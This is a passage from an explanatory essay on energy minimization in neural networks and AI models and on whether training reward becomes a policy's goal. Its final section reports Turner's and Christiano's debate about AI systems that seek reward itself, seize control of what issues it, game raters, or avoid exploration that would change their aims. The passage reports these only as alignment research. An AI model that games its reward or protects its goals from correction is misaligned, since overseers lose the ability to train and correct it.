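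Spurious states become a bigger problem as the network stores more patterns. When a network is in one of its stored patterns, that pattern contributes *N* − 1 to each unit's sum, in the direction that keeps the unit as it is. The other patterns contribute a random amount, whose typical size is the square root of (*p* − 1)(*N* − 1) if the network stores *p* random patterns. For 100 units and 10 patterns, the two contributions are 99 and about 30, so the random part rarely flips a unit. For 50 patterns, they are 99 and about 70, and roughly one unit in 13 has a sum of the wrong sign. Each unit that flips then makes further errors more likely.

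In Hopfield's simulations with 100 units, the network almost always kept five patterns exactly. With 15 patterns, about half drifted by fewer than five units and the rest to quite different states. He put the limit at about 0.15*N* patterns for a network of *N* units. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985), in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*, used methods from the physics of disordered magnets to calculate a limit of 0.138*N* for very large networks, or about 138 patterns for 1,000 units. Recalled patterns have errors in about 1.5 per cent of their units just below the limit, and recall of every pattern fails above it. The limit comes from the storage rule, since the same network with better-chosen weights can hold up to 2*N* random patterns, a result that Pham credits to Elizabeth Gardner. Later versions with steeper energy functions hold far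 more, and one of them has an update rule of the same form as attention, a central operation in today's language models.

Amit and colleagues also found that when a network stores between 0.051*N* and 0.138*N* patterns, some states that resemble none of the patterns have lower energy than the patterns do. The network still recalls a stored pattern when it starts nearby, because it can't reach those lower states without first raising its energy, which its updates never do. It is therefore inaccurate to say even that a Hopfield network seeks the lowest energy.

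A state counts as spurious if the engineer did not mean to store it, but some spurious states are useful. Pham describes recent work in which the stored patterns shared some structure instead of being random. Networks overloaded with such patterns formed new resting states near unstored examples of the same kind, which is a simple form of generalization.

### What breaks the guarantee

The proof that the network comes to rest requires symmetric weights. Suppose a network has two units, with a weight of 1 from unit 2 to unit 1 and a weight of −1 from unit 1 to unit 2. Updating unit 1 sets it equal to unit 2, and updating unit 2 sets it to the opposite of unit 1. If the units take turns, starting with unit 2, the network goes from (1, 1) to (1, −1), (−1, −1), (−1, 1) and back to (1, 1), and repeats this cycle forever. No energy function could fall at every step, because the network returns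 to its starting state.

Asymmetry does less damage in practice than this example suggests. Hopfield gave networks of 30 units random asymmetric weights and ran them from random starts. They usually came to rest, and in 50 trials with the same weights, a network would end in one of only two or three states. Occasionally a network alternated between two states or wandered among a few similar ones. Hopfield explained that each flip changes the energy by the sum of two amounts, one always negative and the other random with an average of zero, so the asymmetry acts like noise on top of a general downward trend. Pham argues that recall depends on basins of attraction, and that a network can have them without an energy function.

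The proof also assumes that only one unit changes at a time. If all the units of the four-unit network with a single stored pattern update at once from (1, −1, −1, 1), a state on the ridge, they all flip to give (−1, 1, 1, −1). On the next update they all flip back, and the cycle repeats indefinitely. The energy stays at 2, even though each flip would have lowered it if the other units had not changed. Gradient descent with too large a step fails in a similar way. According to *On the Convergence Properties of the Hopfield Model* (1990), networks with symmetric weights and simultaneous updates always end either at rest or in a cycle of two states. With arbitrary weights, the cycles can be exponentially long.

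### Random updates and Boltzmann machines

A Boltzmann machine keeps the symmetric weights and energy function of a Hopfield network but makes the updates random. Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski designed it for problems with many soft constraints, such as interpreting an image, in *A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines* (1985). Each unit stands for a hypothesis, and the weight between two units reflects how well their hypotheses go together. The energy measures how badly a combination of hypotheses violates the constraints. A Hopfield network can get stuck in a mediocre combination, but a Boltzmann machine can leave it because its updates sometimes raise the energy.

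For units with values of +1 and −1, the probability that an update sets unit *i* to +1 is

1 / (1 + *e*^(−2*h*ᵢ/*T*)).

The number *T* is called the temperature. When *T* is close to zero, this rule is practically the same as Hopfield's, and when *T* is very high, each update is a coin toss. At a temperature of 2, unit 4 in the state (1, 1, −1, 1) has a 95 per cent chance of changing to −1.

A network with such updates never comes to rest, but the share of time it spends in each state approaches a value proportional to *e*^(−*E*/*T*). At a temperature of 2, the four-unit network with one stored pattern spends about 40 per cent of its time in the stored pattern, 40 per cent in the inverted pattern, 16 per cent across the eight states with energy 0 and 4 per cent across the six states on the ridge.

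These shares do not depend on the starting state. Even if the network starts in the stored pattern, it will eventually be equally likely to be in that pattern or the inverted one. Over shorter periods the start still matters, especially at low temperatures. At a temperature of 1, only about one update in 400 flips a unit out of the stored pattern, and the next few updates usually flip it back. Ackley and colleagues recommended starting at a high temperature and lowering it gradually, so that the network first finds a broad region of low energy and then a low point within it.

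Some noise can also improve recall by making mixtures of stored patterns unstable while the patterns remain stable. For networks with few stored patterns, *Spin-glass models of neural networks* (1985) showed that mixtures become unstable at about 46 per cent of the temperature at which the stored patterns do.

Boltzmann machines also learn by gradient descent, so one system contains both kinds of downhill movement. Ackley and colleagues defined a loss, *G*, that measures how far the frequencies of the patterns a freely running network produces differ from their frequencies in the training data. To lower *G*, the training program compares how often two units are on together when the data fix some of the units and when the network runs freely. It then changes the weight between them in proportion to the difference. *G* depends on the weights, while the energy also depends on the current state.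 When *G* reaches zero, the network still visits high-energy states, as often as the corresponding patterns occur in the data.

### Whether the network wants to recover the memory

A Hopfield network has both of Nagel's signs of goal-directedness. It reaches the same pattern from many damaged versions, and it returns to that pattern if someone flips a few of its units. Saying that it "wants" to recover the memory is natural and has some merit.

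The best argument for this description is that it predicts a lot from very little information. Someone who knows the stored pattern, but not the weights or the order of updates, can tell where the four-unit network will end up after one unit has changed. The description also still applies when the connections are altered. Hopfield replaced every weight with just its sign, and in other simulations he removed one direction of each connection. The networks made more errors but could still recall patterns. A list of the weights would not make this shared ability obvious. Unlike a marble, a network also has a standard of success, which it fails to meet when it settles into a mixture of three memories instead of recalling one.

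Saying that a Hopfield network "settles into the nearest stored pattern" yields the same predictions as saying that it wants to reach that pattern. The people who stored the pattern set the standard of success, since the update rule treats the pattern and its inverse alike.

Where the two descriptions differ, the energy account is right. Suppose someone holds units 3 and 4 of the four-unit network at +1, the wrong value for both, while units 1 and 2 start at +1, the right value. A system that wanted to recover as much of the memory as possible would leave units 1 and 2 alone. But the sum for unit 1 is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so it flips. The sum for unit 2 is then −3, so it flips too, and the network ends in the inverted pattern, with every unit wrong. Saying that the network wants low energy doesn't fit either, because overloaded networks settle into stored patterns even when lower-energy states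 exist. The only "desire" left is to make any single flip that lowers the energy, which just restates the update rule.

The same mathematics also describes systems that few people would say have desires. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (Yampolskaya and Mehta, 2025) reviews how it has been used to model cells that develop into different types and molecules that assemble themselves into structures. If settling into a stored pattern were enough for wanting, the molecules would want to assemble, and Nagel's worry about a superfluous concept would apply again.

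A falcon's muscles and neurons also obey equations, and the falcon may still want its prey, so that comparison does not settle the matter alone. But the falcon can take another route when one is blocked, and on the action-based theory, its beliefs about where the prey is would guide that choice. A Hopfield network can correct a unit only by flipping it. Ackley and colleagues describe a unit that is on as a hypothesis the system "accepts", which sounds like a belief. Even taken literally, though, the belief would be about what an image shows, and the network does nothing with it. A robot that used a recalled pattern to find its way to a charging station would be a better candidate for having a desire, but it would desire the charging station rather than the pattern.

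## Energy minimization while current AI models run

A Hopfield network keeps updating until its activations stop changing. Most language models in use today have no such stopping rule. They are transformers, which pass a text through a fixed stack of layers and then output a probability for every possible next token, even if the activations were still changing at the last layer. Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025) point out in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* that an ordinary transformer therefore cannot spend more computation on a hard token than on an easy one. A chatbot repeats the whole pass for every token it writes, so it makes more passes if it writes out its reasoning before answering. But each pass is a different computation because it starts from a longer text, and none continues until the activations stop changing.

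Some newer systems lower an energy as they run. Attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different parts of a text, is closely related to recall in a Hopfield network. This might suggest that every transformer settles into a low-energy state.

### Attention and modern Hopfield networks

The overlap between a stored pattern and the current state of a Hopfield network is the number of units that match minus the number that differ. Apart from a constant, the classical energy is minus half the sum of the squared overlaps. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, replaced the square with a higher power. In a network of 100 units, a pattern that matches the state exactly has an overlap of 100, while an unrelated random pattern typically has one of about 10. Squaring makes the matching pattern's contribution 100 times as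 large as the other's, and cubing makes it 1,000 times as large. This larger gap lets the network store more patterns before they interfere with one another. With a power of *n*, the capacity of a network of *N* units grows in proportion to *N*ⁿ⁻¹.

Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, used an exponential function instead of a power and let the units take any value, not just +1 and −1. If the stored patterns are *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, and the state is *ξ*, one update is

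new *ξ* = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ = *e*^(*β* *x*ᵢ·*ξ*) / Σⱼ *e*^(*β* *x*ⱼ·*ξ*).

The network compares the state with every pattern, converts the similarities into positive weights that add up to 1, and replaces the state with the weighted average of the patterns. The larger *β* is, the more weight the most similar pattern gets. Ramsauer and colleagues found an energy function for this rule and proved that repeated updates lower it towards its value at a resting point.

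Suppose the patterns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the state is (0.8, 0.2) and *β* is 4. The first number in the state rises from 0.8 to 0.917, then 0.966, then 0.976, and settles near 0.979, close to the first pattern. If *β* is 1, the first number instead falls to 0.646, then 0.572, and approaches 0.5, so the network ends at the average of the two patterns.

An attention layer's weights turn each token's activations into three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The layer compares a token's query with the keys, turns the similarities into shares using the formula above, and outputs the average of the values weighted by those shares. This is one Hopfield update with the query as the state and the keys as the stored patterns, except that the layer averages the values instead of the keys.

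The link explains part of what attention computes. A query can retrieve a single matching item from the text or blend several, depending on how well separated the keys are. Ramsauer and colleagues found that attention mostly averages over all tokens in early layers and tends to average over smaller groups in later layers.

But attention makes only one update. In the example with *β* = 4, it would stop at 0.917. This can be nearly enough, since Ramsauer and colleagues proved that one update lands very close to the resting point when the patterns are well separated. The larger obstacle is that the landscape changes from layer to layer, because each layer has different weights and the "stored patterns" are tokens of the current text, whose activations also change. A stack of layers is therefore not a series of steps down one slope.

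Even a single layer lowers an energy only under special conditions. *Attention as Intrinsic Optimizer* (Ren, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) shows that attention is exactly one step of gradient descent on a suitable energy if the other tokens stay fixed and the matrix that produces the values is a multiple of the one that compares queries with keys. Ordinary training does not impose that relation between the matrices. According to *Recurrent Self-Attention Dynamics* (2025), energy accounts usually assume symmetric weights, a single set of queries and keys per layer, and continuous time instead of separate layers. The paper relaxes the first two assumptions only in part.

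Mireles James (2026), in *From Low-Dimensional Chaos to High-Dimensional Dynamics in Self-Attention Systems*, examines what happens when the weights are not symmetric. The model is an idealized transformer with endless depth and the same weights throughout, and its tokens are points moving on a curve or surface. With suitably symmetric weights, the tokens always come to rest. With other weights, three tokens that start at the same place on a circle can travel round it forever, and in some cases tokens that start slightly apart join the same motion. In a simulation of 60 tokens, small differences between starting states grew along at least 26 independent directions, a sign of chaos. Asymmetric weights can similarly keep a Hopfield network cycling. Training doesn't restrict a transformer's weights, so there is no general reason to expect it to settle, even if someone could run it for longer.

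### Energy-Based Transformers

Gladstone and colleagues built a transformer that does minimize an energy while it runs. Its output is a single number that rates how well a candidate prediction fits a context, with lower numbers for a better fit. In a language model, the context is the text so far and the prediction is a list of probabilities for the next token. To make a prediction, the program

1. starts with a random prediction;
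2. runs the transformer on the context and the prediction to get the energy;
3. works out how the energy would change if each number in the prediction rose slightly;
4. changes the prediction a little in the direction that lowers the energy;
5. repeats steps 2 to 4 until the energy stops falling or a set number of steps has passed.

Step 4 follows the same rule as training, but it changes the prediction and leaves the weights fixed.

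Instead of computing a move, the network in the cart described earlier could give each candidate move *m* an energy of ½(*m* − *wd*)², where *d* is the distance to the lamp and *w* is a weight. If *d* is 4 and *w* is 0.5, the slope is *m* − 2. Starting from *m* = 0 with a step size of 0.5, the candidate move goes to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, approaching 2. Training is a separate descent that changes *w*. If *w* is 0.2, the candidate settles at 0.8. The loss compares that with the correct move of 2, and training raises *w* so that the candidate settles nearer to 2 next time. If a fault later sets *w* to 0.9, the candidate settles at 3.6. That move is wrong, but its energy is zero, the minimum, because the energy measures only how well the move agrees with what the weights encode. The loss would show the error because it measures agreement with the data.

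The two descents interact during training, because the program calculates the loss from the prediction at the end of the inner descent. It has to trace the effect of each weight back through all the inner steps, which requires slopes of slopes and a lot of computation. The number of inner steps also affects the weights. If the cart always took two steps from *m* = 0 during training, the move would be 3*w*, and the loss would be lowest at *w* = 2/3. The bottom of the energy landscape would then be at 2.67, so a third step would take the move past the correct answer, 2, to 2.33. Gladstone and colleagues varied the number and size of the inner steps at random during training, among other measures. When they kept the number constant, extra steps after training did not improve results on a test of matching brackets. With all the measures in place, extra steps improved perplexity, a score for text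 prediction on which lower is better, by 7 per cent. Generating several predictions and keeping the one with the lowest energy raised the improvement to 19 per cent.

Gladstone and colleagues mainly compared the energy-based models with Transformer++, a standard recipe for training ordinary transformers. As they increased the amount of data, the number of weights and other quantities, the energy-based models improved at a rate up to 35 per cent higher than this baseline. In one comparison, the energy-based model had a worse perplexity than the baseline on its training corpus, 33.4 against 31.4, but did better on three of four other datasets. On text unlike the training data, additional computation improved the energy-based model's predictions by up to 29 per cent but did not improve the baseline's.

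That last comparison somewhat favors the new design, since an ordinary transformer cannot devote more computation to a single token. Larger models get a similar benefit by writing out their reasoning, but this did not help either kind of model at the sizes Gladstone and colleagues had the resources to train, which went up to 800 million weights. The energy-based models also need more computation per prediction, and a poor choice of step size often made training unstable. The result was clearer on images, where the energy-based model removed noise better than a diffusion transformer, the usual choice for the task, while running the network 1 per cent as often.

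Even these models do not always converge. Gladstone and colleagues tracked the energy for each token and found that it fell quickly for easy words such as "the" and "but". It stayed higher for harder words such as "fox" and "problem", and did not converge in the steps allowed.

Pu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEBFM*, trained energy-based language models with up to 1.03 billion weights. The descent changes a separate list of activations, which the network then uses to predict the next token. After training on one of three collections of text, the largest model averaged 44.7 per cent on 19 question-answering tasks, against 39.8 per cent for an ordinary transformer with the same number of layers. But the published training settings allow only one descent step, which starts from random noise. One step may improve a prediction, but it is hardly convergence, so these results give little evidence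 about whether convergence itself is useful.

### When the updates really go downhill

An Energy-Based Transformer uses an ordinary transformer to calculate the energy. Dehmamy, Hoover and colleagues (2025), in *NRGPT*, instead designed an energy whose slope has nearly the same form as a transformer layer. The model applies this one layer again and again, and each application is an update of the form

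change in activations = −*η* × slope of the energy.

Here *η* is a matrix that training can adjust, and it can turn a step sideways or uphill, so having an energy function does not guarantee that the updates lower the energy. Dehmamy and colleagues proved that the energy must eventually fall if *η* is a positive multiple of the scale factors that the model uses to keep its activations in a standard range.

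The proof shows that energy falls eventually, rather than at every step, because each token has its own energy, which also depends on the tokens before it. The first token's energy depends on no other token, so it falls until that token settles. The second token's landscape then stops changing and its energy falls too, and so on through the text. Until the earlier tokens settle, a token's energy can rise even though its own steps point downhill, as a ball can gain height while rolling down a ramp that someone is lifting. In experiments with arithmetic on lists of numbers, Dehmamy and colleagues fixed *η* to meet the condition and ran the model for 30 steps. Every run ended with lower energy than it began with, although individual tokens' energies sometimes rose along the way.

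Without the restriction on *η*, the energy need not fall, and the trained model may use the landscape in some other way. Dehmamy and colleagues note that the versions that do true gradient descent do not necessarily perform best. On a large collection of web text, NRGPT reached a loss of 3.47, compared with 3.45 for an ordinary transformer layer applied repeatedly and 2.92 for a standard transformer with 12 different layers and more weights. Most of the gap between NRGPT and the standard transformer therefore seems to come from reusing one layer, not from the energy function.

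Other language models also reuse a block of layers, without any energy function, and the activations in some of these "looped" models still come to rest. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026) examines one called Huginn and counts a token as converged once its activations change by less than 2 per cent per pass. Tokens converged after different numbers of passes, and later tokens sometimes converged before earlier ones. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that only some designs converge, and that these seem better able to use extra passes. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that performance often peaks after a certain number of passes and then collapses. Training the models to approach stable resting points reduced the problem.

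A deep equilibrium model uses an equation solver to find a pattern of activations that its layer would leave unchanged, and takes that pattern as the result. The pattern need not be the lowest point of any energy function, so a network can reach equilibrium without minimizing anything we could identify in advance.

### Planning by minimizing an energy

All these models settle into a prediction or a pattern of activations, while some robots settle into a plan. In 2022 the computer scientist Yann LeCun proposed a design called JEPA, in which a network predicts a compressed description of what will happen next instead of every pixel of the next image. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) explains how later researchers used such predictors for planning, by searching for actions whose predicted result is close to a goal.

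*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a working system for controlling a robot. A person gives the robot a picture of the desired result, such as an object in a new place. One network, the encoder, turns this picture and the current camera image into lists of numbers. The planner samples many random sequences of actions, and a second network, the predictor, predicts the list for the scene after each sequence. The energy of a sequence is the total difference between its predicted list and the goal's list. The planner keeps the sequences with the lowest energies, samples new ones near them and repeats this several times. The robot carries out only the first action of the final plan, takes a new image and plans again.

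A system of the same type in *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning* (2026) repeats this cycle until it reaches the goal or its move limit, with the weights of both networks fixed throughout. *RoboJEPA* (2026) applies the approach with a predictor of up to 8 billion weights. The search is still energy minimization, though it resembles a cloud of points contracting around a low place more than a ball rolling into it.

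The robot can have a goal even though its planner only minimizes an energy. The minimization happens inside the computer, while the robot moves an object in the room towards the place shown in the picture. If someone pushes the object away, the next camera image changes the energy of every action sequence, and the new search ends at different actions that still lead to the same place. The robot thus corrects its course by minimizing the energy again. A goal-directed system can therefore contain a part that only seeks equilibrium.

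The predictor's output also plays at least part of the role that beliefs play in the action-based theory of desire, which nothing in the Hopfield network did. If the predictor changes and now predicts that the left-hand route will fail, the planner will choose another route to the same goal.

The planner looks only a fixed number of actions ahead. If getting round an obstacle takes more actions than that, every sequence that begins the detour may end farther from the goal than staying put, in which case the robot will remain behind the obstacle. The energy measures how much the encoder's descriptions of two images differ, so the robot will also treat a scene as a success if the encoder cannot distinguish it from the goal. *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* describes the results of earlier JEPA planners as promising but still limited.

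A person can change the goal by supplying a different picture, without retraining anything. Dai and Du describe how engineers can also pose a new planning problem with the same learned parts by adding energies together, for instance one for plausible movements, one for a destination and one for obstacles. The method works only if each energy is accurate and no single one outweighs the rest.

### Gradient descent on examples in a prompt

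Ordinary transformers may sometimes perform gradient descent while they run, although nobody designed them to. When a prompt contains a few examples of a task, a language model can often complete a new case correctly without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) proposed that the activations carry out gradient descent on a loss calculated from the examples.

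A small example shows how attention could carry out a step of gradient descent. Suppose the prompt gives two pairs of numbers, (1, 2) and (2, 4), and asks what goes with 3. Gradient descent could fit the rule *y* = *vx* to these pairs. If *v* starts at 0 and the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, the slope is −(1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = −10. One step of size 0.2 gives *v* = 2, so the answer is 6. Attention without the exponential function can compute the same answer. It multiplies the new input by each earlier input and its matching output, adds the results, and scales the sum by 0.2, which gives 0.2 × (3 × 1 × 2 + 3 × 2 × 4) = 6. This is the same calculation in a different order, and *v* never appears as one of the network's weights.

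*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* showed that a single layer of this simplified attention can perform a step of gradient descent, and that training on regression problems produced weights that matched the paper's construction. *Context Collapse* (2026) reviews related results. One is that the best possible single layer performs one step of gradient descent with the slope rescaled differently in different directions, and that each further layer can add another step.

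This is good evidence about small transformers trained on regression. The inner loss in these networks measures how well a rule fits the examples in one prompt, while the training loss measures errors on new cases across many prompts. A network that carries out an optimization therefore need not be optimizing the loss its engineers trained it on.

The evidence is much weaker for language models. Dehmamy and colleagues point out that the constructions omit the exponential function that real attention uses. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (2023) objects that the earlier experiments trained networks specifically to learn from examples, whereas language models acquire the ability from ordinary text. It also reports that in-context learning and gradient descent respond differently to the order of the examples. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*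 (2023) re-examined measurements that had seemed to show a resemblance between the two in language models and found that untrained models, which cannot learn from examples, scored about as high.

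## How loss and reward shape a policy, and whether they become its goal

Training changes a network according to its outputs on the training data. Two networks that give the same outputs on that data have the same loss, even if they would act differently in situations the data didn't include. We learn what a policy pursues mostly from how it acts in those other situations.

### Equal loss, different behaviour

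Suppose a network with two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and two weights, *u* and *v*, outputs *ux*₁ + *vx*₂. Engineers train it to output 1 on data in which both inputs are always 1. The output on this data is *u* + *v*, and the loss is (*u* + *v* − 1)²/2. The slope of the loss is *u* + *v* − 1 for both weights, so each step of gradient descent changes them by the same amount. Their sum approaches 1 and their difference never changes.

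If the weights start at (0, 0), the difference between them is 0 and training ends at (0.5, 0.5). If they start at (1, −1), the difference is 2 and training ends at (1.5, −0.5). The loss falls to zero in both runs, and it is the same at every step because the sum of the weights starts at 0 in each and grows at the same rate. Engineers who watched only the loss could not tell the runs apart, but they could do so immediately by testing the models on new inputs.

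| Input (*x*₁, *x*₂) | Output after starting at (0, 0) | Output after starting at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), as in training | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Here the zero-loss weights form a line, and every point on it gives a different policy, unlike in the cart described earlier, where different weights could give exactly the same policy.

Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, would remove the influence of the starting point because it also shrinks the difference between *u* and *v*. Both runs would end near (0.5, 0.5). The decay rule, rather than the data, would then determine how the network treats (1, 0), whether or not the engineers wanted an even split.

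### How reward changes a policy

In reinforcement learning, policy-gradient methods turn the reward for an action into a change in the weights:

change in weights = step size × reward × slope of the log-probability of the action taken.

The last factor is the direction in which moving the weights makes that action more likely. The reward determines how far they move, and a negative reward moves them the opposite way. *Simple statistical gradient-following algorithms for connectionist reinforcement learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced a family of such rules called REINFORCE and showed that they follow the gradient of expected reward.

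A minimal example is a policy that chooses between two levers, left and right. It has one weight, *θ*, and chooses left with probability *p* = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶿ). When *θ* is 0, *p* is 0.50, and the slope of log *p* with respect to *θ* is 1 − *p*, or 0.5. If left earns a reward of 1 and the step size is 1, choosing left adds this slope to *θ*, which raises *θ* to 0.5 and *p* to 0.62. A second rewarded choice of left adds 0.38 to *θ* and raises *p* to 0.71. If right earns no reward, choosing it leaves *θ* and *p* unchanged.

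The average change in *θ* over both possible choices is *p*(1 − *p*), which is also the slope of the expected reward. On average, the method therefore moves uphill on expected reward, just as gradient descent moves downhill on loss.

Only differences in reward affect that average. If someone adds 10 to both rewards, choosing left first raises *p* to 0.996 and choosing right first lowers it to 0.007, but the average change in *θ* is still 0.25. Engineers usually prevent these large swings by subtracting a baseline, such as the average recent reward. Subtracting a baseline of 10 restores the original updates, so a reward of 11 has the same effect as a reward of 1 did before. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that reward is a quantity of something good that the policy receives.

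Suppose the engineers freeze the weights when *p* is 0.62 and swap the rewards, so that choosing right earns a reward of 1 and choosing left earns 0. The policy still chooses left 62 per cent of the time, however long it runs, because its weights are frozen and the reward is not one of its inputs. Its average reward falls from 0.62 to 0.38. If training resumes, *p* will fall, but slowly if it starts close to 1. At *p* = 0.99, the policy rarely tries the lever that is now rewarded, and the average change in *θ* is about 1/25 of what it is at *p* = 0.50.

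The combination of policy and training program tends towards whichever lever pays. The policy alone tends towards left.

### Turner's argument that reward is not the goal

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) built a general argument on this difference. Turner, an AI alignment researcher, thought that many people misunderstood what reward does and therefore expected a sufficiently capable AI system trained with rewards to want reward for its own sake and, for instance, to seize control of whatever issues it.

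The essay defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that gets a lot of reward and also reliably chooses "reward but no task completion" over "task completion but no reward". The definition concerns choices, so an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward. In a note added in 2023, Turner limited the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which have no built-in component for predicting the consequences of actions.

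In Turner's main example, a person presses a button that issues a reward each time a robot puts rubbish in the bin. Each update makes the robot more likely to act the same way in similar circumstances, such as by reaching out when it detects rubbish nearby. The robot's computations at those moments probably concern rubbish, so training builds up dispositions about rubbish.

Later the robot learns that the button causes the updates. If it pressed the button itself, it would become more likely to press it again. But no earlier update has favoured pressing buttons, and Turner sees no reason why the robot would start. A robot that already pursued tidy rooms would even have a reason to avoid the button, because it could predict that pressing it would train it to stop tidying.

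Turner answers the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects equally for everything that goes along with high reward. If an agent gets reward only by reaching a place that contains the only red object, training selects for reaching that place and for reaching red things just as strongly as for getting reward. Similarly, few people aim for genetic fitness, although evolution selected for it.

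Proofs that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the highest reward don't support the objection either, because they assume that the agent explores enough to discover every source of reward. If they applied to people, Turner writes, a person's learning process could force them to become a drug addict, since some drug is extremely rewarding.

The argument shows that "this policy wants reward" does not follow from "training selected this policy for its reward". It gives much less reason to think that reward-seeking is unlikely. Turner allows that training could strengthen thoughts about reward in an agent that already has them, and expects capable agents to care about reward to some lesser extent. This concession matters more for language models because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, as Turner acknowledged in 2025.

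Turner also corrected the original wording, which said that reward strengthens the computations that led to an action. An update strengthens whatever would make the action more likely, which may differ from the computations that led to it. In the two-input network, for example, neither weight contributes to the output at (0, 0), yet the first step increases both.

### Selection and exploration

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Turner's essay. He wrote that when a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so he expects gradient descent to favour the first policy over time. Turner's argument depends on reward and task completion going together, and Christiano thinks they rarely match perfectly in practice. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of an AI system that learns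 from human ratings, which may almost always be able to do slightly better by working out what the rater will like.

The equation for the two levers shows roughly how much a small mismatch matters. Suppose the levers are two strategies, "do the task", which earns a reward of 1, and "do whatever scores best", which earns 1.1. With a baseline of 1 and a step size of 1, the second strategy's share of choices rises from 50 to 90 per cent in about 130 choices. Reaching 50 per cent takes about 1,100 choices if its share starts at 1 per cent, and about 100,000 if it starts at 0.01 per cent. If the policy never tries the second strategy, its share stays at zero. If the two strategies earn the same reward, the updates favour neither on average.

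Turner and Christiano disagree about the same two quantities, although real networks do not contain two neat strategies. Christiano expects a lasting gap in reward and a policy clever enough to find the behaviour that earns more. Turner expects that behaviour to occur rarely while the policy is still easy to change, and expects a policy that already has other aims to avoid it later.

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, partly defended Turner. The first rewarded examples might leave an agent wanting task completion, reward or both. If it wanted task completion and understood its situation, it could deliberately avoid exploring actions that would change what it wants. Byrnes thought this was possible but not certain. It also requires the agent to become that sophisticated before the gap in reward changes what it wants.

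### Policies that track reward while their weights are fixed

The frozen two-lever policy could not respond to the swap because it had no access to the reward. Some networks do receive the reward as an input. Suppose a policy receives its last choice and the reward for it, and follows the rule "repeat a rewarded choice, otherwise switch". When the rewards swap, it chooses the wrong lever once and then the right one every time, with no change to its weights.

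In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) produced networks that do something like this. They trained recurrent networks, which carry activations forward between steps, on thousands of two-lever problems, each with its own payout odds and lasting 100 choices. At every step the network received its previous choice and the resulting reward. They used a model-free policy-gradient method, the kind Turner's argument applies to.

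After training the networks on 20,000 problems, the researchers froze the weights and gave the networks new problems. The networks found the better lever more efficiently than two standard algorithms designed for the purpose, though less efficiently than the best possible method. When the researchers left out the reward input, performance fell to chance. *RL²* (2016) describes the same arrangement as a slow learning process that changes the weights and a fast one that stores its state in the activations.

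In another of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the network gave up immediate reward to gain information. In each game, it pulled a lever five times, choosing among eleven levers. One lever paid 5 and nine paid 1, and the high-paying lever changed from game to game. The eleventh never paid more than 1, but the exact amount showed which lever paid 5. The trained network pulled the eleventh lever first and the high-paying one for the remaining four pulls, averaging about 20.6 per game. Picking one of the other ten at random and staying with it would average about 7.

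A policy-gradient method can therefore produce a policy that adjusts its actions to get more reward, even by an indirect route, which limits Turner's argument. But the number the network tracks is an input, separate from the number that changed its weights. The two were equal during training. After the weights are frozen, only the input remains, and a person could steer the network toward choosing right by entering a 1 each time it did so. The experiments also don't test Turner's definition, because these games have no task apart from collecting reward.

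Language models may do something similar within a conversation. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) had models attempt a problem many times, with all their earlier attempts and the numerical reward for each in the prompt. The models' answers improved as the prompt grew, on tasks that included arithmetic puzzles and creative writing, but improved less when the rewards were left out. Song and colleagues concluded that the models carry out reinforcement learning with fixed weights.

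*Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested that conclusion by giving models false rewards. A model that was maximizing reward should do badly when good attempts are scored low and bad ones high. Yet one model improved almost as much with reversed, random or no rewards as with true ones. In a stricter test, six models received the same earlier attempts with different rewards attached. In 147 of 360 combinations of model and coding problem, the model did better than it had without any examples, but true rewards beat both random and reversed ones in only 14 of those 147.

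The rewards' effect on a model's tendency to repeat an attempt was in the expected direction, but only about 14 per cent as large as the effect of seeing the attempt at all. Kwon and colleagues think the models mostly imitate what is in front of them. Their evidence is better than Song and colleagues' because reversing the rewards tests whether a model uses their meaning, which a general improvement over time does not. But it covers small and medium-sized models, and the largest current models may behave differently. Wang and colleagues' networks had to learn to use the reward because nothing else in their input showed which lever was better, whereas a language model usually has plenty of other clues.

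### Model-based agents

Turner's restriction to model-free methods leaves out agents that choose actions by predicting their results. The robot planners described earlier work this way, with a picture as the goal. If engineers have the planner score actions by predicted future reward instead of distance to the picture, it will choose whatever it predicts will be rewarded most. Such an agent comes closer to seeking reward by design. In the two-lever case, if someone corrected its predictions after the swap, it would choose right without ever having been rewarded for it.

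Even then, it pursues high *predicted* reward. If the predictor was trained only on rewarded red doors, it may predict a reward for any red object, and the planner will head for red objects.

The restriction also describes how engineers train a network, not necessarily what the network learns to do. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make it unsolvable. The network had no built-in predictor, and the training method was model-free.

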